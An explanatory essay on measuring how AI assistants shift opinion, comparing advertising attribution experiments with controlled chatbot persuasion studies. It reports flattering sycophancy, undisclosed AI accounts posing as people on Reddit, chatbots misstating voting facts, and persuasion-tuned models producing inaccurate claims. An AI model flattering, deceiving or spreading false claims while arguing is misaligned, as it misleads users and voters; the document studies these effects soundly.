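# Measuring how AI assistants influence society when the influence cannot be observed directly

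## What is being measured, and where it goes out of sight

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or an AI search feature that people use for their own purposes. Its influence on society is the difference it makes to what people believe and do, including people who have never used one but hear from those who have. Researchers can measure fairly well how one conversation in a study changes a participant's opinion. The influence of assistants in daily use is much harder to measure, because most of it happens in private conversations and spreads through private messages. Advertisers faced a similar problem, and randomized experiments later showed that their estimates from exposure records were often off by a factor of several.

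Ruth, an invented voter, lives in a county that wants a new tax to repair its libraries. She is inclined to vote against it. One evening she asks an assistant what the tax would cost her. The assistant says $40 a year, mentions that two branches have closed, and lists a few arguments on each side. Ruth ends the evening slightly less opposed. The next day her brother complains about the tax in the family chat, and she writes back that it is only $40 and that the libraries are in bad shape. He doesn't reply. Her niece, who had not heard of the measure, reads the message and votes for it.

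The model's output influences what Ruth believes, which influences what she does, which in turn influences what her relatives hear. Different people can see different steps.

| Link | The provider | The user | An outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model outputs | Usually has the text in its logs | Reads it | Sees it only if the user or provider shares it |
| What the user believes | Can guess from what she types | Knows her view now, less surely her view before | Can ask her in a survey |
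| What the user does | Sees little outside its own app | Knows | Can ask her, but the ballot is secret |
| What others hear | Sees nothing | Sees her own message, not where it goes next | Sees it only if someone in the chat shares it |

The provider has the best record of the cause but almost no record of the result. Nobody can trace the niece's vote back to the assistant, because the niece does not know that the $40 came from an assistant, and Ruth does not know how her niece voted.

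Ruth's own testimony has limits too. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives conditions for saying that a person has handed part of the work of forming a belief to an AI system. The framing or recommendation in the system's output must have been a real cause of the belief, and the person must then reason from the belief or act on it. In the full case, the belief also persists and guides her in other settings. Guingrich and colleagues point out that the output can cause a belief even when the person feels that she made up her own mind, so Ruth could answer every question honestly and still be wrong about whether the assistant influenced her.

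### Four reasons the influence is hard to see

The simplest reason this influence is hard to observe is that the conversations are private. In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The public knows about it because he told a reporter, and NPR published the story as *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Most such conversations leave only a log on a company's servers. This obstacle, at least, is removable in principle, because the provider could analyse its logs and publish the findings.

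Private sharing is a different obstacle, and the provider cannot remove it. When Ruth retypes a figure into the family chat or repeats it over dinner, she leaves no link to count and no trace in the assistant's logs. A researcher who collects public posts will miss it too.

People also present AI text as their own. If Ruth had pasted in the assistant's paragraph under her own name, even a researcher with full access to the family chat would have recorded it as her opinion in her words. In the best-documented case of AI text passing for a person's, a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses those accounts' comments, which is possible only because the comments were public and a corpus of them was later released. The case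 is unusual because ordinary users who paste AI text into emails don't release those emails for study.

Finally, the change may be too small or too slow for the person to notice. Better access would not help, because even the person, who has complete access, cannot report the change. Guingrich and colleagues give a mundane example. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. The newcomer keeps going back. No single visit feels like a change of outlook, but over the months they come to seem, to others and then to themselves, like a Waitrose sort of person. With other advice, they might have gone to the cheaper Aldi.

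*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with multi-turn spoken conversations, reports that it is still unclear how shifts of this kind build up over routine conversations. Its results suggest that a user's impression of a conversation is a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter the user, was nearly universal in the conversations. It shaped how people experienced them but did not influence whether their opinions changed.

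Small changes may add up across users instead of cancelling out. Most users talk to one of a few models, as Guingrich and colleagues note, so an update to one of those models could push a great many people in the same direction at once.

### What an effect is, and how a coin toss finds it

Saying that the assistant changed Ruth's view means comparing the view she holds now with the one she would hold if she had spent the same evening without the assistant. That second view is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every method for measuring influence needs a substitute for it.

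The obvious way to estimate what askers would have thought without the assistant is to look at people who did not ask. Suppose that 400 of the county's 1,000 voters ask an assistant about the library tax, and that 60% of them favour the tax, against 45% of the 600 who do not ask. Suppose also that the askers are younger and use libraries more, and that 56% of them would have favoured the tax anyway. The assistant then accounts for only 4 of the 15 percentage points between the groups. The other 11 are *selection bias*, error that arises because people who were exposed already differed from people who were not. In a real county nobody knows the 56% figure, and adjusting for age and library use helps only as far as those two things capture the difference.

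Random assignment gets round this. Researchers recruit 200 voters and let chance pick 100 of them, who receive free access to an assistant and a suggestion to ask it about the tax. The other 100 receive nothing. Because only chance separated the two groups, each should contain about as many library lovers as the other, and the group without the offer shows roughly what would have happened to the group with it. Afterwards 53 people in the offered group favour the tax and 50 in the comparison group. The *effect of assignment* is 3 points. (A real trial would need far more than 200 people to tell 3 votes from luck. The numbers here are small to keep the arithmetic in view.)

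Not everyone takes up an offer. Suppose 60 of the 100 people with the offer asked about the tax, and so did 10 of the 100 without it, using assistants they already had. The offer raised exposure by 50 percentage points. If it worked only by getting people to ask, those 50 extra askers produced the whole 3-point difference, and the *effect on the exposed* is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6 points. This estimate is wrong if the offer affected people in any other way. For example, if the suggestion itself made people think about libraries, the estimate would wrongly count that effect as the assistant's. The calculation also assumes that the offer discouraged nobody from asking.

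The 6 points describe only the people who asked the assistant because of the offer. Those who would have asked anyway are in both groups in about equal numbers, so they cancel out of the comparison and the trial gives no estimate for them. This matters a good deal for assistants already in wide use, because these people are their ordinary users.

Suppose 2 of the 50 supporters in the comparison group hold that view only because a sister in the other group wrote to them about the $40. This is *spillover*, an effect on people who were not treated. Without it, the comparison group would have had 48 supporters and the measured difference would have been 5 points, so the trial understated the assistant's influence because that influence spread. Spillover can also reduce support, for instance if the sister's enthusiasm irritates people.

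A government or a worried citizen usually wants to know the *total effect*, which is the difference between a county where everyone has the assistant and one where nobody does, including the effects of neighbours talking to each other. If support would be 57% in the first county and 48% in the second, the total effect is 9 points. Even a well-run experiment on 200 scattered individuals can't measure this, because some of the people around them have the assistant and some don't.

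### The unit

Studies of opinion mostly report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers differ, and it lets researchers compare results from questions with different scales. To understand how large an effect is, readers need to convert it back into points on the original scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, on a five-point scale. In their data, a shift of 0.36 SD equalled 0.49 points, so one SD was about 1.4 points and 0.1 SD was about 0.14.

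The average rises by 0.14 points if 14 people in every 100 move up one step, say from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and the other 86 stay put. It rises by the same amount if 28 people move up a step and 14 move down. The average also doesn't show how many votes would change. If all 14 moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", the vote count would be the same. The conversion from SDs to points holds only for that question and those respondents. Where people agree more with one another and the SD is 0.8 points, 0.1 SD is 0.08 points.

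### Influence, persuasion and harm

Ruth had assumed that the tax would cost her several hundred dollars. If $40 is the correct figure, the assistant influenced her, and most people would say that it helped her. *Influence* covers any difference that an assistant's output makes to belief or behaviour. *Persuasion* is narrower and covers only movement toward a position that the assistant argues for. *Harm* is a judgement on the result, and it needs a standard from outside the measurement, such as whether the belief is false or whether someone steered her without her knowledge. A shift of 0.1 SD in an experiment is influence, but whether it is harmful depends on what the model wrote and whether that was true.

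A wrong answer about a registration deadline can stop someone from voting without persuading them of anything. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The selection of facts is a harder case. ChatGPT replied to Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. That policy is reasonable, but the model still picks which facts about each candidate to include, and that choice can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate.

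Some influence doesn't move people along an opinion scale. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the way a voter already leans, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A study that measures only agreement would record no change in a voter who answered "agree" before and after using the chatbot, even if she would no longer listen to her brother's arguments.

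### How many people, and for what

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year. The two figures can't be added together, because many people use both products, and OpenAI counts users by the week and Google by the month. In the United States, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center polling reported in Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

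Politics and news make up a modest part of this. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Only 1% said they preferred to get their news from chatbots.

The best figure for the November midterms comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% used chatbots for election information. According to a news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3%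 of all adults. The 40% figure is based on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in May, 15% of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. That is nearly twice Pew's 8%, but a plan in spring is not the same as use in October, and registered voters follow politics more closely than adults in general. Embarrassment may also lower these figures. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, and people tend to under-report things they disapprove of.

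All of these surveys asked about chatbots, which people open on purpose. Google says its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The caucusai poll suggested that far more voters would see AI-written election information there than in a chatbot. Someone who searched for a candidate's name and read the paragraph at the top may not remember it as using AI, and so may honestly answer "never".

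## What advertising experiments showed about estimates from exposure records

A count of an assistant's users does not measure how the assistant affected them. Advertisers have the same problem, but they have much better records than anyone has for assistants. A platform such as Facebook logs which user saw which ad, and the advertiser's website tells the platform when that user buys something. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have compared estimates from these records with randomized experiments on the same campaigns. The estimates from records mostly overstated the ads' effects, often by a factor of three or more, though in some campaigns they understated them.

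### Four ways to estimate what an ad did

The advertising industry's usual method is *last-click attribution*. The analyst starts from a purchase, looks back over a fixed period such as seven days, and credits the last ad the buyer clicked (Zettelmeyer, Gordon and Moakler, 2024, *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE)*). If a woman types a shop's name into a search engine, clicks the shop's ad and buys a coat, the ad gets the credit, although she was already looking for that shop. If she sees an ad, doesn't click, and buys the coat the next day, the ad gets no credit, even if it prompted the purchase. The method can therefore overstate or understate an ad's effect, and it has no comparison group to show which.

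The *exposed-versus-unexposed comparison* measures the purchase rate of people who saw the ad against that of people in the same target audience who did not. The problem is that people were not randomly assigned to see the ad.

*Matching* is meant to correct this by comparing people who resemble each other. An analyst might compare a 34-year-old woman who saw the ad with 34-year-old women who did not. When the data include hundreds of characteristics, nobody has an exact match, so analysts usually estimate a *propensity score*, the probability that a person with given characteristics would see the ad, and compare people with similar scores. The result is right only if the data capture everything that affects both seeing the ad and buying the product, which nobody can check without an experiment.

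The experiment is a *lift study*. Facebook randomly splits the advertiser's target audience into a test group, which may see the campaign, and a control group, which never does. Without the campaign, another company's ad would have filled the slot, so control users should see that ad rather than a blank space. Facebook can identify it because each slot is sold by auction. It keeps the campaign's ad in the auctions for control users and, whenever that ad wins, shows the runner-up instead. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, point out that this reproduces what control users would have seen without the campaign only if other advertisers do not change their bids in response to it, which seems safe to assume for short, unannounced campaigns.

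Advertisers usually report the result as *lift*, which is the ad's effect on the purchase rate of people exposed to it, as a percentage of the rate those same people would have had without the ad.

### Why the people who see an ad differ from those who don't

Gordon and colleagues identify three sources of selection bias, one of which is the user's own activity. Someone on a walking holiday who doesn't open Facebook misses the ad, and she doesn't shop online that week either. In a comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't, she would count as evidence that people who miss the ad don't buy.

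Targeting is another reason that people who see an ad differ from people who don't. The advertiser chooses an audience, say women from 18 to 54, and Facebook's delivery system selects who within that audience sees the ad. As the campaign runs, the system identifies which kinds of people tend to buy and bids more to show them the ad, so the ad reaches the people who were most likely to buy anyway.

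Competition in the auction has a similar effect, even if the advertiser and Facebook do nothing to favour likely buyers. If a toy company bids high for mothers during the same weeks, fewer mothers see the advertiser's ad, and mothers make up a larger share of the unexposed group.

These processes usually make the ad look more effective than it was, but they can also do the reverse. A system set to maximise clicks may show the ad mostly to people who click on many ads but buy little. A company selling a complementary product may win ad slots from the advertiser, and some of its customers may then buy the advertiser's product too, which raises purchases among people who never saw the advertiser's ad. These processes don't bias the lift study, because the delivery system treats control users exactly like test users until the final swap.

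### One campaign worked through

Gordon and colleagues' Study 4 was a two-week campaign that a retailer ran on Facebook in the first half of 2015. It covered 25.5 million users, 70% of them in the test group, and the outcome was whether a user bought something on the retailer's website. To protect the retailer, the researchers multiplied every purchase rate by an undisclosed constant, which hides the true levels but does not affect lift.

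| Group | Purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Whole test group | 0.045% |
| Whole control group | 0.033% |
| Test users who saw the ad (37% of the test group) | 0.079% |
| Test users who did not see it (63%) | 0.025% |

The effect of assignment is 0.045 minus 0.033, or 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the effect on exposed users is 0.012 divided by 0.37, or 0.033 points using unrounded rates. Exposed users bought at a rate of 0.079%, so without the ad they would have bought at 0.046%. The lift is 0.033 divided by 0.046, or 73% using unrounded figures. Even with 25.5 million users, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from 49% to 103%.

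An analyst with no control group has only the last two rows and would naturally calculate the lift as (0.079 − 0.025) / 0.025, or 216%, which is three times the experimental result. Selection inflates this figure in two ways. First, the people who saw the ad would have bought at a rate of 0.046% without it, compared with 0.025% for the others, so the ad did not cause 0.021 points of the 0.054-point gap. Second, the analyst divides by 0.025 when the right baseline is 0.046. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of 3 as lift, but by a factor of only 1.6 in percentage points. This difference matters when applying the advertising results to opinion research, which reports points or standard deviations.

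The 2018 manuscript mistakenly gives 316% for this comparison. Dividing 0.079 by 0.025 gives 3.16, so the exposed users bought at 316% of the others' rate, which is 216% *more*. The running text gives the two rates as 0.061% and 0.019%, which don't yield a lift of 316% either. Neha Bhargava, one of the paper's authors, later gave the correct figure, 216%, in the slides for a talk with Brittany Swanson, *How Good Is Your Firm at Measuring Advertising ROI* (2023).

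The manuscript's other exposed-versus-unexposed figures seem to contain the same error, and in one campaign it changes the conclusion. In Study 13, 0.187% of exposed users and 0.309% of unexposed users made a purchase. The manuscript lists a lift of 61%, but those rates give −39%. That is well below the experiment's estimate of −15%, which is itself uncertain (its interval runs from −35% to 20%). Gordon and colleagues write that the simple comparison always overestimates the lift, but with the arithmetic corrected, it does so in 13 of the 14 campaigns with purchase data.

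### What matching recovered

For matching, the researchers had Facebook profile data, about 40 census variables for each user's neighbourhood, a measure of each user's activity in the previous week, and a score that Facebook computes from thousands of behaviours to find people who resemble an advertiser's customers. In Study 4, matching on age and gender alone gave a lift of 222%, no better than not matching. With all the data, three methods gave between 95% and 100%, a plain regression gave 37%, which was too low, and a combination of matching and regression gave 74%, almost exactly the experimental result. The estimates for Study 1 were nearly as accurate. The experiment found a lift of 30% and the best methods gave about 50%, a difference that chance could explain.

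Good data were not enough in Study 9, which had the same kinds of data as those two campaigns and more users, about 71 million. The experiment found a lift of 2.4%, while the closest of the other estimates was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group saw the ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that this gave the delivery system plenty of room to select the people most likely to buy.

In Study 15 the experiment also found a lift of 2.4%, but 81% of the test group had seen the ad. Every method except matching on age and gender gave a negative lift, between −6% and −14%. A retailer relying on those estimates would have concluded that its ads were driving customers away. An analyst could not have known beforehand from the exposure records whether a campaign was more like Study 4, Study 9 or Study 15. In seven of the 14 campaigns with purchase data, the estimates were consistently off by more than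 a factor of three.

The methods were more accurate when the outcome was registering on a website or reaching a particular page. People seldom find such pages without the ad, so existing differences between those who saw the ad and those who didn't bias the estimates less.

Facebook may have held other data that would have corrected the estimates. To see how informative such data would have to be, the researchers simulated a missing variable for each campaign, just strong enough to bring the matching estimate into line with the experiment. In Study 4 a weak variable, about as informative as the census data, was enough, but in Study 9 the variable needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the data they had.

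### A larger and more representative test

Two of the researchers had picked those 15 campaigns by hand, so the results might have been unusual. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments, chosen to represent the large trials that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. (A summary on Gordon's website wrongly gives the number as 25.) The experiments measured 1,673 outcomes. The 2022 team had more than 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely that user was to respond, which help decide who wins the auction.

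They tried matching on the propensity score and a newer method, *double machine learning*. The newer method trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, and it uses both to estimate what the exposed users would have done otherwise. These are the median lifts:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
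| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates from double machine learning differed from the experimental results by more than chance would explain for 75% of the outcomes, and estimates from matching did so for 89%. In roughly four-fifths of cases, though, the adjusted estimate was closer to the experimental result than the simple comparison was. Gordon and colleagues think the remaining error comes more from the data than from the models. A new auction determines who sees an ad each time, and platforms don't normally record everything that went into it.

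According to the published version of *Close Enough?*, its authors have ties to Meta: Gordon and Zettelmeyer worked for Facebook three hours a week to get access to the data, and Moakler is a Meta employee who owns stock. Meta benefits if advertisers believe they need its experiments, but it has little to gain from a finding that its ads do less than the usual methods suggest.

### When eBay switched off its ads

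The best evidence from an advertiser comes from eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes eBay's tests of the ads that appear above search results. In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that contained its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines. It kept 99.5% of the clicks because people who had been clicking the ad clicked the free link below it instead.

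One could object that anyone who types "ebay" is going there anyway. So the researchers also tested general searches such as "used gibson les paul", for which eBay bid on more than 100 million keywords. They stopped those ads on Google in 68 of the 210 US media markets, about 30% of the country's traffic, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. (They drew candidate markets at random and then chose a test group whose past sales had moved in step with the controls, so the assignment was not purely random.)

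Sales that eBay attributed to the ads, meaning purchases within 24 hours of a click on one, fell by more than 72% in the test markets, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had been adding 0.66% to sales, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Nearly all the sales that eBay attributed to the ads would have happened without them.

A simple regression of eBay's revenue on its ad spending implied a return of more than 4,000%. Controlling for region and date lowered the estimate, but it stayed above 1,400%. In the experiment, the estimated return was −63%, with an interval from −124% to −3%, based on public estimates of eBay's revenue and advertising costs.

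The ads brought in new customers and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on regular customers, who were the most exposed to the ads and accounted for most of the clicks and most of the cost.

### Experiments have their own problem

A randomized experiment removes selection bias, but it can still be too imprecise to be useful. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments with US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on the advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or gained 70%.

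An ad's effect on spending is hard to detect because individual spending varies so much. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of a person's purchases was commonly ten times the average. Suppose the average customer spends $10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100, and the ad raises spending by 5%, or 50 cents. Under the standard formula, an experiment needs about 630,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the ad raises spending by only 1%, the experiment needs almost 16 million in each group. Both figures assume that everybody in the test group sees the ad, and they grow quickly if many people don't.

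This makes exposure records look more reliable than trials. Records covering millions of users give a narrow confidence interval even when a large bias centers it on the wrong number, while an unbiased trial may give a wide one. Advertisers keep using the records because a trial that can't distinguish a loss from a healthy profit is little help to a manager who has to set a budget next week.

### The case for using the records anyway

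Good data did work in Study 4, and statistical methods are improving. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared standard statistical estimates of a job-training programme's effect with the results of a randomized experiment, and many of the estimates did not match. In 2015, as Gordon and colleagues recount, Guido Imbens applied newer methods to LaLonde's data and recovered the experimental result. This is progress, although the experimental result had already been published when Imbens started. It was also easier to adjust for differences between trainees and the general population than it is to correct for an advertising algorithm that uses detailed behavioural data to find the people most likely to respond.

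A stronger defence treats each whole campaign as one data point instead of correcting the records person by person. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), by the same team as *Close Enough?*, used 2,226 campaigns that had run as experiments on Meta's platforms to train a model. The model predicts the experimental result from a campaign's characteristics and its ordinary records, such as last-click counts, so an advertiser can apply it to a campaign that had no control group. On campaigns not used to train the model, its predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in the number of extra purchases or other outcomes per dollar, compared with 19% for seven-day last-click counts alone. Decisions based on the model differed from decisions based on the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click counts.

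Exposure records contain useful information, but extracting it takes experiments. Even then, predictions for individual campaigns are rough. In their 2024 slides, Zettelmeyer and colleagues put the typical error of the best version at around half the average effect. They add that the method works only while the relationship between the records and the true effects stays stable. For assistants, nobody has published anything like 2,226 experiments to learn from, and a new model release could suddenly change that relationship.

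### How far assistants resemble ads

People select themselves into conversations with assistants at least as strongly as they select themselves into seeing ads. The closest parallel is eBay's search ads, where exposure also starts with something the user types. Ruth asked about the library tax because she was about to vote on it. Someone who asks an assistant about a ballot measure is probably more likely to vote, follow local news and have talked to her neighbours, whatever the assistant tells her. If the heaviest users of assistants resemble eBay's regular customers, they may not be the most influenced, and an estimate that counts conversations would then give them too much weight, but nobody has tested this.

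Assistants also adapt to their users more thoroughly than an advertising system does. Facebook's algorithm chooses who sees a campaign, but the campaign has only a few fixed ads. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, which depends on how she phrased the question and sometimes on earlier conversations. A voter who asks "Why is the library tax a waste of money?" will probably get some reasons why it is. The log then shows arguments against the tax, followed by a vote against it. An analyst could easily attribute to the assistant an opinion that was already in the voter's question. Matching would require knowing what she thought before her first message, and a log seldom contains that.

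Studies 13 and 15 show why it would be a mistake to divide estimates for assistants by the factor of three from advertising. A similar case could arise with opinion. Suppose the people who ask about the library tax are mostly worried about the cost. Without the assistant, 40% of them would favour the tax, and after asking, 46% do. Among people who don't ask, 45% favour it. Comparing the two groups gives a difference of 1 point, although the true effect on those who asked is 6 points.

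The advertising results do give reason to expect large relative errors when effects are small, because a modest difference between groups can then be larger than the effect. In *Close Enough?*, the median error of double machine learning for final outcomes such as purchases was 77% of the true lift in the tenth of campaigns where the ads worked best, and more than 18,000% in the tenth where they had the smallest positive effect. If assistants shift most opinions only slightly, estimates from usage records will be least reliable for those shifts.

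The comparison with advertising is weaker for outcomes. Code on the retailer's checkout page recorded every purchase by test and control users. No such record exists for opinions, so researchers have to ask people, and some won't answer. Gordon and colleagues left out campaigns that measured their results with surveys, so their findings don't directly show how well exposure records predict a change of mind. One advantage of measuring opinion is that answers on a five-point scale vary far less than spending does. By the same formula as before, an experiment can detect a shift of 0.1 SD with about 1,600 people in each group.

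An unexposed group may also be hard to find. Gordon and colleagues found larger errors where more of the audience had seen the ad, probably because fewer people remained for comparison. In an earlier experiment, Lewis, Rao and Reiley tested an ad that reached 95% of US traffic, so they had to use people in other countries as the unexposed group. The same shortage is likely with AI assistants because they are now so widely used. Most people report not using chatbots for a narrow topic such as the midterms, but some of them will have read an AI summary or heard something from someone who used a chatbot.

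Facebook could detect some of this spillover because it could see when a test user shared an ad with a control user on its own platform. Gordon and Zettelmeyer chose their 15 campaigns partly because those campaigns involved no significant sharing. The company behind Ruth's assistant can't see her family chat, so it couldn't screen out spillover this way.

Finally, Facebook's auction determines what a control user would have seen without the campaign, but nobody knows what Ruth would have done without the assistant. She might have searched the web, asked her brother, opened a rival assistant or voted without asking anyone. In the eBay trials, most of the shoppers who no longer saw the ad reached the site another way. Similarly, if Ruth would have found the $40 figure on the county's website, the assistant made little difference to her view of the tax. An experiment that compares an assistant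 with no information will therefore tend to find a larger effect than one that compares it with a web search.

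## Controlled experiments with a single AI conversation

Researchers can avoid selection bias by deciding who talks to the AI. Several teams have run such experiments with paid online volunteers, mostly using models instructed to argue for one side of a political question. In most of these experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes or less moved opinion by several points on a 100-point scale. They provide much less evidence about how often people have such conversations without being paid.

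### The design

Researchers recruit participants through a site such as Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. Each participant rates a statement, such as "The county should raise a tax to repair its libraries", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Software then randomly assigns participants to a persuasion group or a control group. The persuasion group talks to a model that has hidden instructions to argue for one side. The control group usually talks to a model about something unrelated, such as travel or recycling. After two to ten messages, participants rate the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. Some teams ask everyone to rate the statement again a month or more later.

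Nearly everyone the software assigns to a conversation takes part, so in these experiments the effect of being assigned is almost the same as the effect on those who actually have the conversation. The two effects are rarely this close outside a survey.

Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimated effect far more precise, because most of the variation in second ratings comes from views people already held. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, so the first rating accounted for about 88% of the variation in the second (0.94 squared), and adjusting for it leaves about 12%. With that adjustment, an experiment that needed 1,600 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.1 SD would need only about 190. This works when the two ratings are given minutes apart, but over a month people's ratings drift for many reasons, which makes follow-up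 results less precise.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the model's side. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36–42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month.

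The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased the effect. All figures are points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as it can | 8.3 | 2.3 |
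| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size but differ in their post-training. That difference changed their influence more than a tenfold increase in scale would, so an evaluator can't assume that an update under the same product name leaves a model's influence unchanged. Personalization, a common public worry since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added little.

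Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Instructions that produced more checkable claims also produced larger effects, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. But the gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. After checking a sample of a web-searching model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, the researchers had it rate 466,769 claims, 81% of which it rated as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when the instructions called for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the team combined everything that increased persuasion, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

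The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An assistant could therefore mislead people as a by-product of arguing at length, even if nobody told it to deceive them.

The advantage of factual instructions doesn't hold for every model, so findings about how to instruct one model may not apply to another. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information instructions to four newer models in an experiment with 12,988 people. The instructions reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 percentage points to 13. For the other three models, they made little difference to the effect or increased it slightly. These figures are changes in the share of people who support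 a position, so they aren't comparable with points on the 0–100 scale.

### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans rated their preference before the 2024 election from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those assigned the pro-Harris one. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), the gap was about 10 points under the standard instructions. It shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid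 facts and evidence.

These figures are differences between the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, without a neutral control group. If both were equally persuasive, each chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. Comparing the 10-point difference in Canada directly with the 9.4 points from the British experiments, which had a neutral control group, would therefore make the Canadian effect look twice as large as it was.

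Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without extreme views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 23 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it. Most voters had probably not thought much about psychedelics policy. Ruth's library tax is more like that measure than a choice between Harris and Trump.

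A shift of 2.9 points may also have little effect on how people vote. In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, a referee pointed out that a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way, and asked how many people had changed sides. An unplanned analysis in the final version partly answers this. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one, and the share who said they would vote for Trump was 2.2 points lower.

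Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of American participants' immediate change in view remained more than a month after the conversation, or 25% if everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their old view. This is weaker evidence that the effects last than it appears, because the calculation uses each participant's own change and so gives up the protection of random assignment. It counts any lasting change as an effect of the chatbot, even if someone warmed to Harris because the survey questions made her think. Lin and colleagues consider such cases very unlikely, since the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart.

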